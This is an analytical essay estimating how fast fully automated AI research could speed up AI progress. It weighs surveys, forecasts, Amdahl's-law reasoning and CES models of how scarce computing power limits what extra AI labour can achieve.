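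OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. Each intervention could have been a quick correction or a decision that rescued the whole task, and only tasks that depend on the second kind would need people for long.

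Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), considers OpenAI's results on real research tasks flat. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. That is surprising if judgment is the only thing people still need to provide, because debugging is much closer to coding than to choosing a research direction.

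By contrast, the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" has risen quickly, to 26%. Anthropic used its own models to estimate this share, so it may be too high. More importantly, the share could approach 100% while people still decided what to ask for.

People still seem to make those decisions. Kanke cites a METR risk assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no sign that any of them let AI agents set its research agenda or budget.

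So it makes sense to treat research taste as at least two skills. AI may already match experts at designing experiments for a well-defined problem with a clear score. If that were all that remained, a 15% chance of no gap would look too low. But there is little evidence that AI can decide which problems should get a company's computing power, and the four-year estimate is more plausible for that skill.

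### What researchers expect AI to do last

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, conducted in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected roughly the same order of events. AI would first speed up coding, then do parts of research by itself while people kept control of the overall direction, and finally carry out the whole research cycle.

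They agreed less about what would happen next. One scientist at an AI company thought that an excellent coding model would be "almost already very good" at AI research. A professor predicted that people would become the bottleneck in the final stage and that companies would try hard to remove them. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies.

The order agrees with what Owen's interviewees said in 2024, but neither set of interviews is strong evidence. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom declined, and recruited some of the participants because they had published on AI that improves itself. The interviews also predate most of the recent progress. Even if the order is right, the final stage could last a month or a decade.

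### Can automation outrun the hard tasks?

Progress can keep accelerating while some tasks still need people, provided that AI takes those tasks over fast enough. Let $h(t)$ be the share of the original work that people still do at time $t$. If staff can move to whatever work remains, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to

$$S_{\max}(t)=\frac{1}{h(t)}$$

Suppose people still do 20% of the work, so the limit on the speedup is 5x. If AI takes over half of the remaining human work every six months, the limit rises to 10x, 20x, 40x, and then 80x after two years. Human tasks hold research back the whole time, but research could still get faster and faster. But if 2% of the work can't be automated, the limit never goes above 50x.

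Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a more detailed model by Davidson and colleagues, which covers both software and hardware research. In it, fast enough automation could in principle set off an intelligence explosion even though hard tasks slow it down. Chan, Winter and colleagues call this indirect evidence, and say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they will hold back the rest.

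Kokotajlo has a related idea about coding, described in a note for the AI Futures Project by a co-author who admits to not fully understanding it. AI can reach "escape velocity" without being able to do coding tasks of every length, if the length it can handle grows fast enough to always exceed the length of the tasks it needs to do. For example, suppose AI can do tasks that take a person a week, but research needs some that take four weeks. If AI's limit doubles every four months and the length of the needed tasks doubles every six, AI catches up in two years. If both double every four months, it never catches up.

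These models depend on three conditions. First, the human share has to keep shrinking instead of levelling off. The AI Futures Project assumes this in its model of coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and if the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always do some important tasks better. The project considers that unrealistic, so it lets the curve pass 100%. It may well be right, but because its model assumes that the last human tasks will disappear, the model isn't evidence that they will.

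Second, the speedup has to grow faster than ideas get harder to find, or the doublings of software efficiency won't come any faster.

Third, AI must take over old human tasks faster than new ones appear. If people spend the saved time checking the AIs' work, $h(t)$ measured on last year's tasks will fall even though people are just as busy.

In some models of the most extreme kind of growth, AI's abilities become infinite by a certain date. Ord (2026) also argues, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that this can happen only if the time one AI takes to produce a better successor shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a person had to spend a week approving each successor, that time could never fall below a week. This would rule out infinite growth by a certain date, but progress might still be faster than exponential.

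### How to tell whether the human tasks are disappearing

Following the same named tasks through several generations of models is more useful than tracking a company-wide total, which can hide a task that AI never takes over. If AI does none of a task in one generation and a third of it in the next, the task probably won't need people for much longer. But a task may be a lasting bottleneck if people still do all of it three generations after AI has mastered all the surrounding tasks.

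Why people intervene matters as much as how often they do. They might step in because an agent misread a file or lost track of its instructions, and the next model may not make those mistakes. It would be a worse sign if, on tasks of the same length, people still had to step in just as often with newer models to make the same kind of decision, such as whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

A company could also test whether human judgment still helps. Kanke learned how good the AIs' rankings were by running even the experiments they ranked last. Similarly, a company could run a random sample of the experiments that its AI recommended and its researchers rejected. If those turned out as well as the researchers' own choices, human approval would no longer be improving the results. If the researchers' choices kept doing better by the same margin even as the models improved, their judgment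 would still be a bottleneck.

Measuring how many hours people spend checking AIs' work for each finished result would reveal new human tasks that a fixed list leaves out. If those hours fall as models improve, people are learning to trust the AIs or finding ways to automate the checks.

Finally, companies may keep people in charge of large decisions for legal or safety reasons, even when AI would decide just as well. This slows research by however long the work waits for them. If a director takes an hour to approve work that used to take her staff a 40-hour week, the work can speed up by at most 40 times, unless she approves larger pieces at a time.

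## Estimate the speedup when no research task needs a person

Once no research task needs a person, the five-week project still takes a week because its experiment takes that long to run, so the project goes only 5 times as fast. It would go faster if the AI could get the same answer from a smaller experiment or choose a more informative one. The speedup therefore depends on how much more a huge, fast and skilled workforce can learn from the same computing power.

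Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a progress multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher. They imagined a leading company in 2027 with the computing power of 10 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. The company could run 200,000 copies of the AI on 5% of that computing power. They counted these copies as 50,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as the best human. They then estimated the multiplier in three ways.

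| Method | Estimate | 90% interval | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply separate gains | 417 | 130 to 1,900 | Kokotajlo and Lifland's own guesses |
| Start from faster staff, then adjust | 26 | 8 to 139 | Informal polls of 185 and 6 people, a survey of 8, and their own guesses |
| Adjust a direct survey | 24 | 5 to 112 | Interviews with 5 people, the same survey of 8, and their own guesses |

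They thought the second and third methods were more reliable, and were surprised that the two gave such similar answers.

### Multiplying separate gains

The first method extends the one that gave a speedup of 5 for superhuman coders. It multiplies that 5 by seven factors for what AI researchers could add.

| Further change | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| More flexible prioritization | 1.5x to 3x |
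| Debugging experiment designs and stopping experiments early | 1.5x to 3x |
| Even smaller experiments | 1.5x to 3x |
| Even fancier experiments | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Blind spots from lack of diversity | 0.3x to 1x |
| Better research taste from the quantity of AI labour | 2x to 8x |
| Better research taste from its quality | 1.5x to 5x |

Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected the result of 417 because it "feels too high". The seven factors multiply to about 83, but their product would have to be only 5 to give the final estimate of 25.

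Overlap between the factors could explain much of the excess. Suppose half of a company's chip time goes to experiments that turn out to be useless. The company could double its progress either by stopping those experiments almost as soon as they start or by never choosing them. Doing both would still only double its progress, but multiplying the two gains gives a factor of four.

The two guesses about research taste are large, and the coding estimate didn't include them, but they don't account for all of the excess. If we leave them out and take the middle of each remaining range on a logarithmic scale, the estimated speedup is still about 34. Three of the remaining factors are further rounds of gains that Kokotajlo and Lifland had already counted once for coding. This strengthens the case that the estimate of 5 for superhuman coding is also too high.

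### Starting from faster staff

The second method starts with a simpler case, in which a company's own employees work 30 times as fast but have no more chips than before. When a researcher waits a day for an experiment, it now feels to her like a month. She also has a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of her work as she did before.

Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore needed to know how much a shortage of computing power slows researchers down. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers at leading AI companies use more computing power than those six, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40%. They then estimated that researchers with a thirtieth of the computing power would work at 22% of their present speed. Working 30 times as fast but making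 only 22% as much progress per hour of work gives a speedup of 6.6, which they rounded to 7.

They didn't explain how they got from 40% to 22%. If every cut of the same proportion had the same effect, a thirtyfold cut would leave

$$0.4^{\log_{10}30}\approx0.26$$

and the speedup would be about 7.8. A figure of 22% makes sense if cuts hurt more as computing power gets scarcer. Three adjustments turn the 7 into an estimate for superhuman AI researchers.

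| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Staff work 30 times as fast | 7 | 7 |
| The company has 30 times as many workers | 3 | 21 |
| Every worker is as good as the best one | 2.5 | 53 |
| The workers are mostly copies of each other | about 0.5 | 26 |

The factor of 3 for extra workers is estimated from what they would do when experiments are scarce. They could put far more thought into designing each experiment, watch it and stop it once another looked more valuable, and debate what the results meant. They could also work on subjects that need few chips, such as the theory of machine learning.

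To get the 2.5, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Real companies already have some excellent researchers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland took half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which is $\sqrt{6.25}=2.5$. They call the last factor, for lack of diversity, a wild guess, with a range from about a quarter to almost no loss.

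Replacing 22% with 26% would raise the final answer only from 26 to 29. The choice of 40% matters much more. With the poll's median of 60% instead, the first step would give about 14, and the final answer would be about 52. The six people's answers ranged from 20% to 100%, so the first step could give anything from 3 to 30.

### Five researchers on abundant AI labour

The third method starts from interviews in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies had replaced each employee. Each copy had the original's skills and thought 30 times as fast. In this scenario, the company's computing power kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had enough additional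 computing power to run the copies.

The interviewees estimated how long a given amount of AI progress would take in this scenario. They also considered a large project they had worked on.

| Researcher | Normal progress, and time needed in the scenario | Implied speedup | Speedup of a past project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5x to 3x | 1.5x |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3x | 2x to 10x |
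| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20x | 8x to 11x, possibly much more |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10x, later about 3x | 10x |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3x, later 5x to 10x | No estimate |

Most of them thought the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more labour would not help enormously. They disagreed mainly about how much more a company could learn from the same chips. One thought competent researchers already choose experiments about as well as anyone could, because the results are so noisy. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value and a much larger workforce would pick more of them.

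They also disagreed about waste. One said companies already use their chips very efficiently, especially for large experiments. Another thought a company of AIs could gain a lot by avoiding ordinary office problems, such as teams pursuing projects of doubtful value and executives who can't keep up with what everyone is doing.

Small experiments would speed up the most, because much of the effort they take is writing code. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which worked on GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2. Other work, such as writing better prompts or fine-tuning specialised models, needs few large experiments. One researcher would have most of the copies write training data for the next model. Another pointed out that fields like robotics depend on data from the physical world, and thinking can't directly speed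 up collecting it.

Forethought found the five interviewees through the authors' professional networks and considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews are also two and a half years old, so none of them had worked with anything like today's coding agents.

Kokotajlo and Lifland summarised the five answers as an average speedup of about 5x. They doubled that because the interviewees were estimating the speedup of all AI progress, about half of which comes from larger training runs that AI labour wouldn't speed up. They then multiplied by 2.5 because the interviewees had imagined copies of the existing staff rather than the best researcher. This gives about 25x, and their simulation gave 24x.

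There are so few answers that removing one can change the average a lot. Without Researcher 3, the average falls from 5x to about 3.5x, and without Researcher 1 it rises to about 6.7x.

The interviews are weaker evidence against the first method than the averages suggest. On average, the interviewees' guesses about separate gains, such as experiments that never have bugs, came to far more when multiplied together than their direct answers. But the largest mismatch comes from Researcher 3, whose separate guesses multiply to at least 400. Researcher 5's multiply to about 1.5, less than that researcher's direct answer. Most of the guesses also applied only to the experimental part of a project.

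### How much the agreement is worth

The second and third estimates both use the factor of 2.5, so an error in those eight friends' answers would move both in the same direction. If the true factor were 1.25, the two estimates would fall to 13 and 12. They agree even without the shared factor, since the second method then gives about 10 and the third gives just under 10.

A larger problem is that Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't treat the two estimates alike, so the close match between 26 and 24 is partly luck. They cut the second estimate by about half because the AIs would be copies of each other, but they made no such cut to the third, which raised everyone to the level of the best researcher. The same cut would lower the third estimate to about 12. Greenblatt's figure of two-thirds for software's share of AI progress would lower it further, to about 9.

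The people they asked were also guessing about AIs that nobody has used. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from tools they used every day, yet Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is probably too high.

A 25-fold speedup is a reasonable guess, but it isn't well measured. Defensible changes to the assumptions give speedups from about 9 to about 50. Hardly any give one close to 1, and few give one close to 417.

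### The company with slower staff

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland tried to estimate the speedup by asking how much having less labour would slow research down. They described three imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future, SlowCorp has much less labour, and AutomatedCorp has fully automated its research.

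| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after fast hiring | World's 100 best |
| Chips (H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |
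| Chips per worker | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of work by AIs that are 50 times as fast as people. In that calendar year, AutomatedCorp has 10 million chips, the same as NormalCorp. The table lists a fiftieth of the chips for 50 times as long to show how little computing power is available per hour of AI work.

Greenblatt, the main author, guessed that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. That would make progress at NormalCorp at least ten times as fast as at SlowCorp. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp also multiplies working time by 50, adds proportionally more workers and improves their quality. Greenblatt concluded that this step should also speed up progress by at least 10x, and his best guess was about 20x.

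Anyone who expects full automation to achieve little has to either accept that SlowCorp would do almost as well as NormalCorp or explain why adding labour helps so much less than removing it hurts. Chan, Winter and colleagues also consider reducing labour, and think AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers worked at a tenth of the speed.

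Greenblatt's guess of 20x doesn't independently support 25x, because the two figures apply to different cases. Greenblatt assumed faster and more numerous AIs than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, and he assumed that the company had overcome any lack of diversity among them. Without the deduction for lack of diversity, Kokotajlo and Lifland's second method gives 53x. So for similar AIs, Greenblatt expects less than half the speedup they do.

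The AIs he described may also arrive some time after full automation, because he thought the first AIs able to do all the research might be slower and fewer. He described the company after their costs had dropped.

### Does adding labour help as much as removing it hurts?

The comparison assumes that multiplying labour by some factor speeds up research about as much as dividing labour by that factor slows it down. Greenblatt and Lifland list several reasons why this might not be true.

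Adding workers brings diminishing returns, so Greenblatt gave SlowCorp a fifth as many workers as NormalCorp, but gave AutomatedCorp 50 times as many as NormalCorp. If the value of a workforce grows as its size to the power 0.7 below 4,000 people and 0.3 above that, the two increases in size raise its value by about the same factor, since $5^{0.7}\approx3.1$ and $50^{0.3}\approx3.2$.

A week may also be an unnaturally short time for research. People need time to get started, so in a year they may achieve much more than 50 times what they achieve in a week. Greenblatt agreed that this makes SlowCorp look worse than it should, and suggested giving its staff two weeks.

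The change in quality is also asymmetrical. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp gains many researchers as good as its existing best. If a few outstanding people produce most of the progress, losing them reduces progress more than adding copies of them increases it. Greenblatt kept the asymmetry because removing it would have required imagining AIs far better than any person.

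A more basic worry is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, so much more research labor might add little. Similarly, a farmer with enough water for her land would lose most of her wheat with 100 times less water, but would gain little from 100 times more. Greenblatt doubted that AI research is like this. The computing power used in AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, and extra computing power was still useful. Companies also can't hire staff who think 50 times as fast, so they can't reach the ideal balance.

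He also imagined aliens who think 50 times slower than people, have only median researchers, and own as many chips as we do. They could ask the same question about speeding up their research, and the answer would be a speedup as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. We have no particular reason to think that returns to labour drop sharply at exactly the speed of human thought.

This is a good argument for someone who knows nothing about how AI research responds to more labour, but the poll of six researchers gives a little evidence. Their median answer implies that staff ten times as fast, with a tenth of the computing power per hour of work, would make progress $10\times0.6=6$ times as fast. The same people thought that ten times more computing power would make them only 1.18 times as productive. Staff ten times as slow would have ten times more computing power per hour of work,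 so progress would be about $10/1.18\approx8.5$ times slower. Slowing people down tenfold would therefore change the pace of progress by a somewhat larger factor than speeding them up tenfold. Combining the 40% figure for leading companies with the top of the Twitter poll's range gives a similar result, with a speedup of 4 and a slowdown of 5. The difference could be much larger for a 50-fold change.

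### What the commenters objected to

Commenters under *Slow corporations* raised some points that the list leaves out or treats too briefly. The most important is that AI companies have adapted to their current ratio of labour to chips. SlowCorp's staff would struggle to use 625,000 chips each, and couldn't complete an ordinary training run in a week. A company that had always worked with so little labour would have found ways to train models in a day and automated much more of its testing. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much.

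This weakens the estimate considerably, because part of SlowCorp's failure comes from the sudden change, and that part isn't evidence of what AutomatedCorp would gain. AutomatedCorp would have to adapt too, though it has plenty of labour to do so. Its adjustment would also be larger. In the table, chips per worker fall by a factor of 250 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp, but by 2,500 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp.

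A second commenter noticed that a hardware limit was affecting their intuition, though Greenblatt had asked readers to ignore it. Using 50 times as many chips isn't enough to shorten a year-long training run to a week, because the chips have to exchange data. The commenter thought a slow company whose staff worked one four-hour session a year for 50 years would do far better than SlowCorp, though still much worse than AutomatedCorp.

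Greenblatt's point about the growth in computing power also drew the objection that the largest models grew too, so the number of experiments researchers could run at close to full size didn't rise ten-million-fold. If those are the experiments that matter, the history since 2012 doesn't show that research can adapt to any ratio of labour to chips. Greenblatt replied that a company could aim for smaller models and run many experiments near that size.

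Others questioned the value of so much extra thought. One suspected that thinking longer about the next experiment soon stops helping. Another thought that 1,000 research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and considered 10x more likely than 20x. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp doesn't rely mainly on having more workers. Even under the most pessimistic estimate he had heard of the benefit of adding workers, having 50 times as many would be worth about as much as making them 5 times as fast, and AutomatedCorp's workers are already 50 times as fast.

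Most of these objections lower the estimate, but not to near 1. For Greenblatt's comparison, 10 seems a better central guess than 20, because the sudden-change problem exaggerates the slowdown he started from. Together with the corrected surveys, this suggests that a superhuman AI researcher would speed up AI research roughly 10 to 25 times, if the people surveyed were right about how much a shortage of chips would slow it.

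### Activities that nobody has listed

Greenblatt put an early version of the comparison to Newman in the comments under *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He described a company of 300 people who worked at a hundredth of normal speed and were no better than the median American machine-learning researcher. Newman found this helpful but wasn't persuaded, mainly because he thought improving models might involve activities other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data.

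If those activities are tasks, the comparison already covers them, because the slow company would be slow at them too and a superhuman AI researcher is fast at them by definition. Newman's doubt is more serious for the surveys. A researcher asked how much faster a past project would have gone will probably think of the coding and experiments, and may forget the months somebody else spent hiring specialists to check the data.

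Newman also worried about things that the company can't easily get more of, including human experts' time and data that AI can't generate. As in his example of 200 activities, if 1% of the work couldn't be sped up, the estimate for the superhuman AI researcher would fall only from 25 to about 20, but the estimates for the two later milestones could be far too high. Those estimates also have less evidence behind them, because Kokotajlo and Lifland had to extrapolate from differences between human researchers to AIs far better than any human.

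### From a multiplier to a year of progress

If a company's software progress were 20 times as fast on the first day of full automation, the company probably wouldn't make 20 years of AI progress in the following year. Normal AI progress also comes from larger training runs, and the remaining ideas get harder to find. Greenblatt and Lifland thought an initial multiplier above 20 would produce at least three years of overall AI progress within a year.

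Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes an initial speedup of 2x to 32x and simulates the progress that follows with a fixed supply of chips. It gives about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. It treats 30 years of progress in one year as out of reach without a major new paradigm.

Forecasters in a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* were more sceptical about the near future. They estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. Estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Such an AI may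 still be well short of a superhuman AI researcher, so these forecasts don't directly contradict a multiplier of 10 to 25. But they show that many experienced forecasters doubt that even very capable AI researchers would triple the pace of progress.

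## Test the estimate against limited computing power

AI that does every research task better than people doesn't immediately give a company more chips. Computing power for experiments is an input to research, not a task, so Greenblatt's argument about tasks doesn't cover it, as he said himself. The estimate of a 10- to 25-fold speedup already allows for scarce chips, but part of that allowance came from an informal poll of six people.

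In the five-week project, the experiment takes 20% of the time. If AIs do the other four weeks of work 30 times as fast, the project takes just under eight days instead of 35. By Amdahl's law, the speedup is

$$S=\frac{1}{0.2+0.8/30}\approx4.4$$

and it stays below 5 however fast the AIs become.

Even 4.4 may be too high, because the chips may not be free whenever an experiment is ready. Suppose the company staggers five such projects so that each uses all the chips for one week in five. The chips are then always busy, so staff who work 30 times as fast can't run any extra experiments, though they may learn more from each one.

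### The ceiling on the speedup

The CES formula used earlier for research tasks can also represent how well extra labour makes up for scarce chips. Let $L$ be the amount of research labour and $K$ the amount of experiment compute, both as multiples of what the company has now. With equal weights, the pace of software progress is

$$Y=\big(0.5\,K^{\rho}+0.5\,L^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

Tom Davidson uses this version in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks the most likely values of $\rho$ are between −0.2 and 0. If $\rho$ is −0.2 and the company gets no more chips, 30 times as much labour makes progress about 4 times as fast, and 900 times as much labour makes it about 10 times as fast. With unlimited labour, the second term in the brackets falls to zero, so progress can be at most $0.5^{-5}=32$ times as fast.

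| $\rho$ (elasticity of substitution) | Labour 30x | Labour 900x | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (0.5) | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 (0.71) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 (0.83) | 4.1 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 (0.91) | 4.7 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 (1, Cobb–Douglas) | 5.5 | 30 | No ceiling |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to $\rho$, but the speedup from 30 times the labour isn't. The April 2025 definition of a superhuman AI researcher implies at least 900 times the labour of a company's staff. With that much labour, a speedup of 10 to 25 requires $\rho$ to be between about −0.2 and −0.03. If $\rho$ is −0.2, the AIs couldn't reach the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 for the later milestones in *AI 2027* unless they also made each chip more useful.

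The weights also matter a lot, though Davidson keeps them equal and considers them less important than $\rho$. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the weight on each input equals its share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If research as a whole has the same split, computing power gets a weight of two-thirds. At $\rho=-0.2$, the ceiling then falls from 32 to 7.6, and the speedup from 900 times the labour falls from 10 to about 4.

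### Why the ceiling might be low

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written in early 2025, argues that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher working on Gemini, who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". In a Cobb–Douglas formula, that guess corresponds to an exponent of 0.7 on computing power, which leaves 0.3 for labour. Multiplying labour by 900 would then make progress only about 8 times as fast.

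The six AI safety researchers in Kokotajlo and Lifland's poll expected far less from ten times the computing power, a gain of 18%. These were all quick guesses by people who do different work. The Gemini researcher's guess is probably more relevant to a leading AI company, which trains very large models. But a bigger computing budget would also have let the Gemini team train bigger models, and training bigger models isn't software progress.

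Inference Magazine also points out that AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. It guesses that a company uses 60% of its chips to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. It concludes that a company should run AI researchers only if their ideas are better than those of the best humans.

That goes too far, because running no copies makes sense only if extra labour is almost worthless without extra chips. Suppose the AI researchers took half of the chips used for experiments and provided 900 times the labour. With equal weights and $\rho=-0.2$, progress would still be about 6 times as fast as before. OpenAI evidently thinks extra labour is worth some chips. In a July 2026 announcement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, it reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding AIs internally had grown 100-fold in six months.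 The share may have been tiny at the start, but OpenAI was choosing to run AIs on chips that could have run experiments.

Writers at Epoch AI made a more general argument for a low ceiling, which Davidson set out to answer. They noted that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy, and cited an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research were similar, $\rho$ would be about −0.4 and progress could be at most about 6 times as fast. They expected a software-only acceleration to fade before efficiency had improved tenfold, but said they knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

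### Davidson's replies

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of $\rho$ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling anywhere from about 2 to 100. He objects that these estimates come from data in which labour per unit of capital varies by only about a factor of two, so applying them to a 900-fold change means extrapolating far beyond the data. They also measure what happens when firms hire more workers, not when the workers think faster or have better ideas. The first objection only makes the ceiling more uncertain, but the second is a good reason to expect a higher one.

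Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but eventually invent ways of working that suit the new mix. A factory might take years to do that, but AIs that work 30 times as fast as people could do a year's worth of reorganising in 12 days. This seems right for planning and rewriting software, but a company may need experiments to find out which new ways of working are better, and faster AIs wouldn't make the chips run those experiments any faster.

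Another reply is that a company can improve AI in several ways and needs only one that works without many chips. It could learn from very small experiments, design more informative ones, build better software around existing models or improve its training data. A manufacturer has fewer options, because a washing machine factory can't learn much from making tiny washing machines. But each method may stop producing gains, and nobody has measured how much progress each could provide.

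Davidson gives most weight to these routes and to a judgment about the ceiling itself. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than 10-fold, and fairly implausible that they would speed it up less than 30-fold. He bases his range for $\rho$, −0.2 to 0, on these intuitions. He formed them partly by talking to AI researchers, and he refers readers to Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for more detail. The speedup of 10 at $\rho=-0.2$ is therefore hardly independent support for Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier.

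His most interesting reply is that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. Labour and experiments would then both grow, and the shortage would ease as software improved.

One objection is that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't increase that number, because companies use them to make the largest models more capable. Davidson replies that the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed down.

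### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of AI companies. When chips become cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily use one instead of the other should buy many more chips per employee. If it needs them in fixed proportions, it should hardly change the mix. This gives the equation

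$$\ln\!\left(\frac{K}{H}\right)=\sigma\,\ln\!\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)+\text{constant}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the wage, $r$ is the price of computing power, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. For example, if chips become half as expensive relative to staff and companies respond by using four times as much computing power per employee, $\sigma$ is 2.

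They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, and wages from company accounts where possible and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements. Their figures for training compute and the cost of renting chips came from Epoch AI.

They then repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments in place of total research compute. They counted these experiments by dividing a company's research compute by the compute it used for training. If both double, the company can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

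| Version of the analysis | $\sigma$ for labour and total compute | $\sigma$ for labour and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may have begun to help | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Variation in local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

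The main estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power are 2.58 and −0.10. At 2.58, labour is a good substitute for computing power, so there is no ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up progress. If the two inputs have equal weights, 900 times the labour would make progress about 300 times as fast. The model doesn't allow an elasticity below zero, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, labour and computing power are needed in fixed proportions, so extra labour would not speed up progress unless the company could also run more near-frontier experiments.

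Whitfill and Wu say that their results stay qualitatively similar in every variation they tried. That slightly overstates the similarity, because the estimated elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, where a ceiling appears. With equal weights, the ceiling would be about 300, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an elasticity just above 1.

The most important quantity, research compute, has the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for it, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which would mean that research used nine times as much compute as those runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the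 true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if it had changed.

The assumption also makes the second analysis look more precise than it is. Since research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, nearly the same numbers appear on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the analysis accounts for 98% of the variation. In the first analysis, some of the growth in chips per employee may have come from companies discovering that larger models worked better, rather than from falling prices. If so, 2.58 is too high.

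I would not choose between these estimates on the strength of 27 observations, and neither do Whitfill and Wu.

Both later co-wrote the economics paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive. The study does show that much depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Chan, Winter and colleagues reach the same view in their review of the evidence, and say nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow in this way.

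### Improvements that appear only at large scale

In a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives a reason to think that scale matters. He discusses *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study led by Hans Gundlach that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a training run of $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run of $3\times10^{16}$. If the trend held up to $10^{23}$ operations, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

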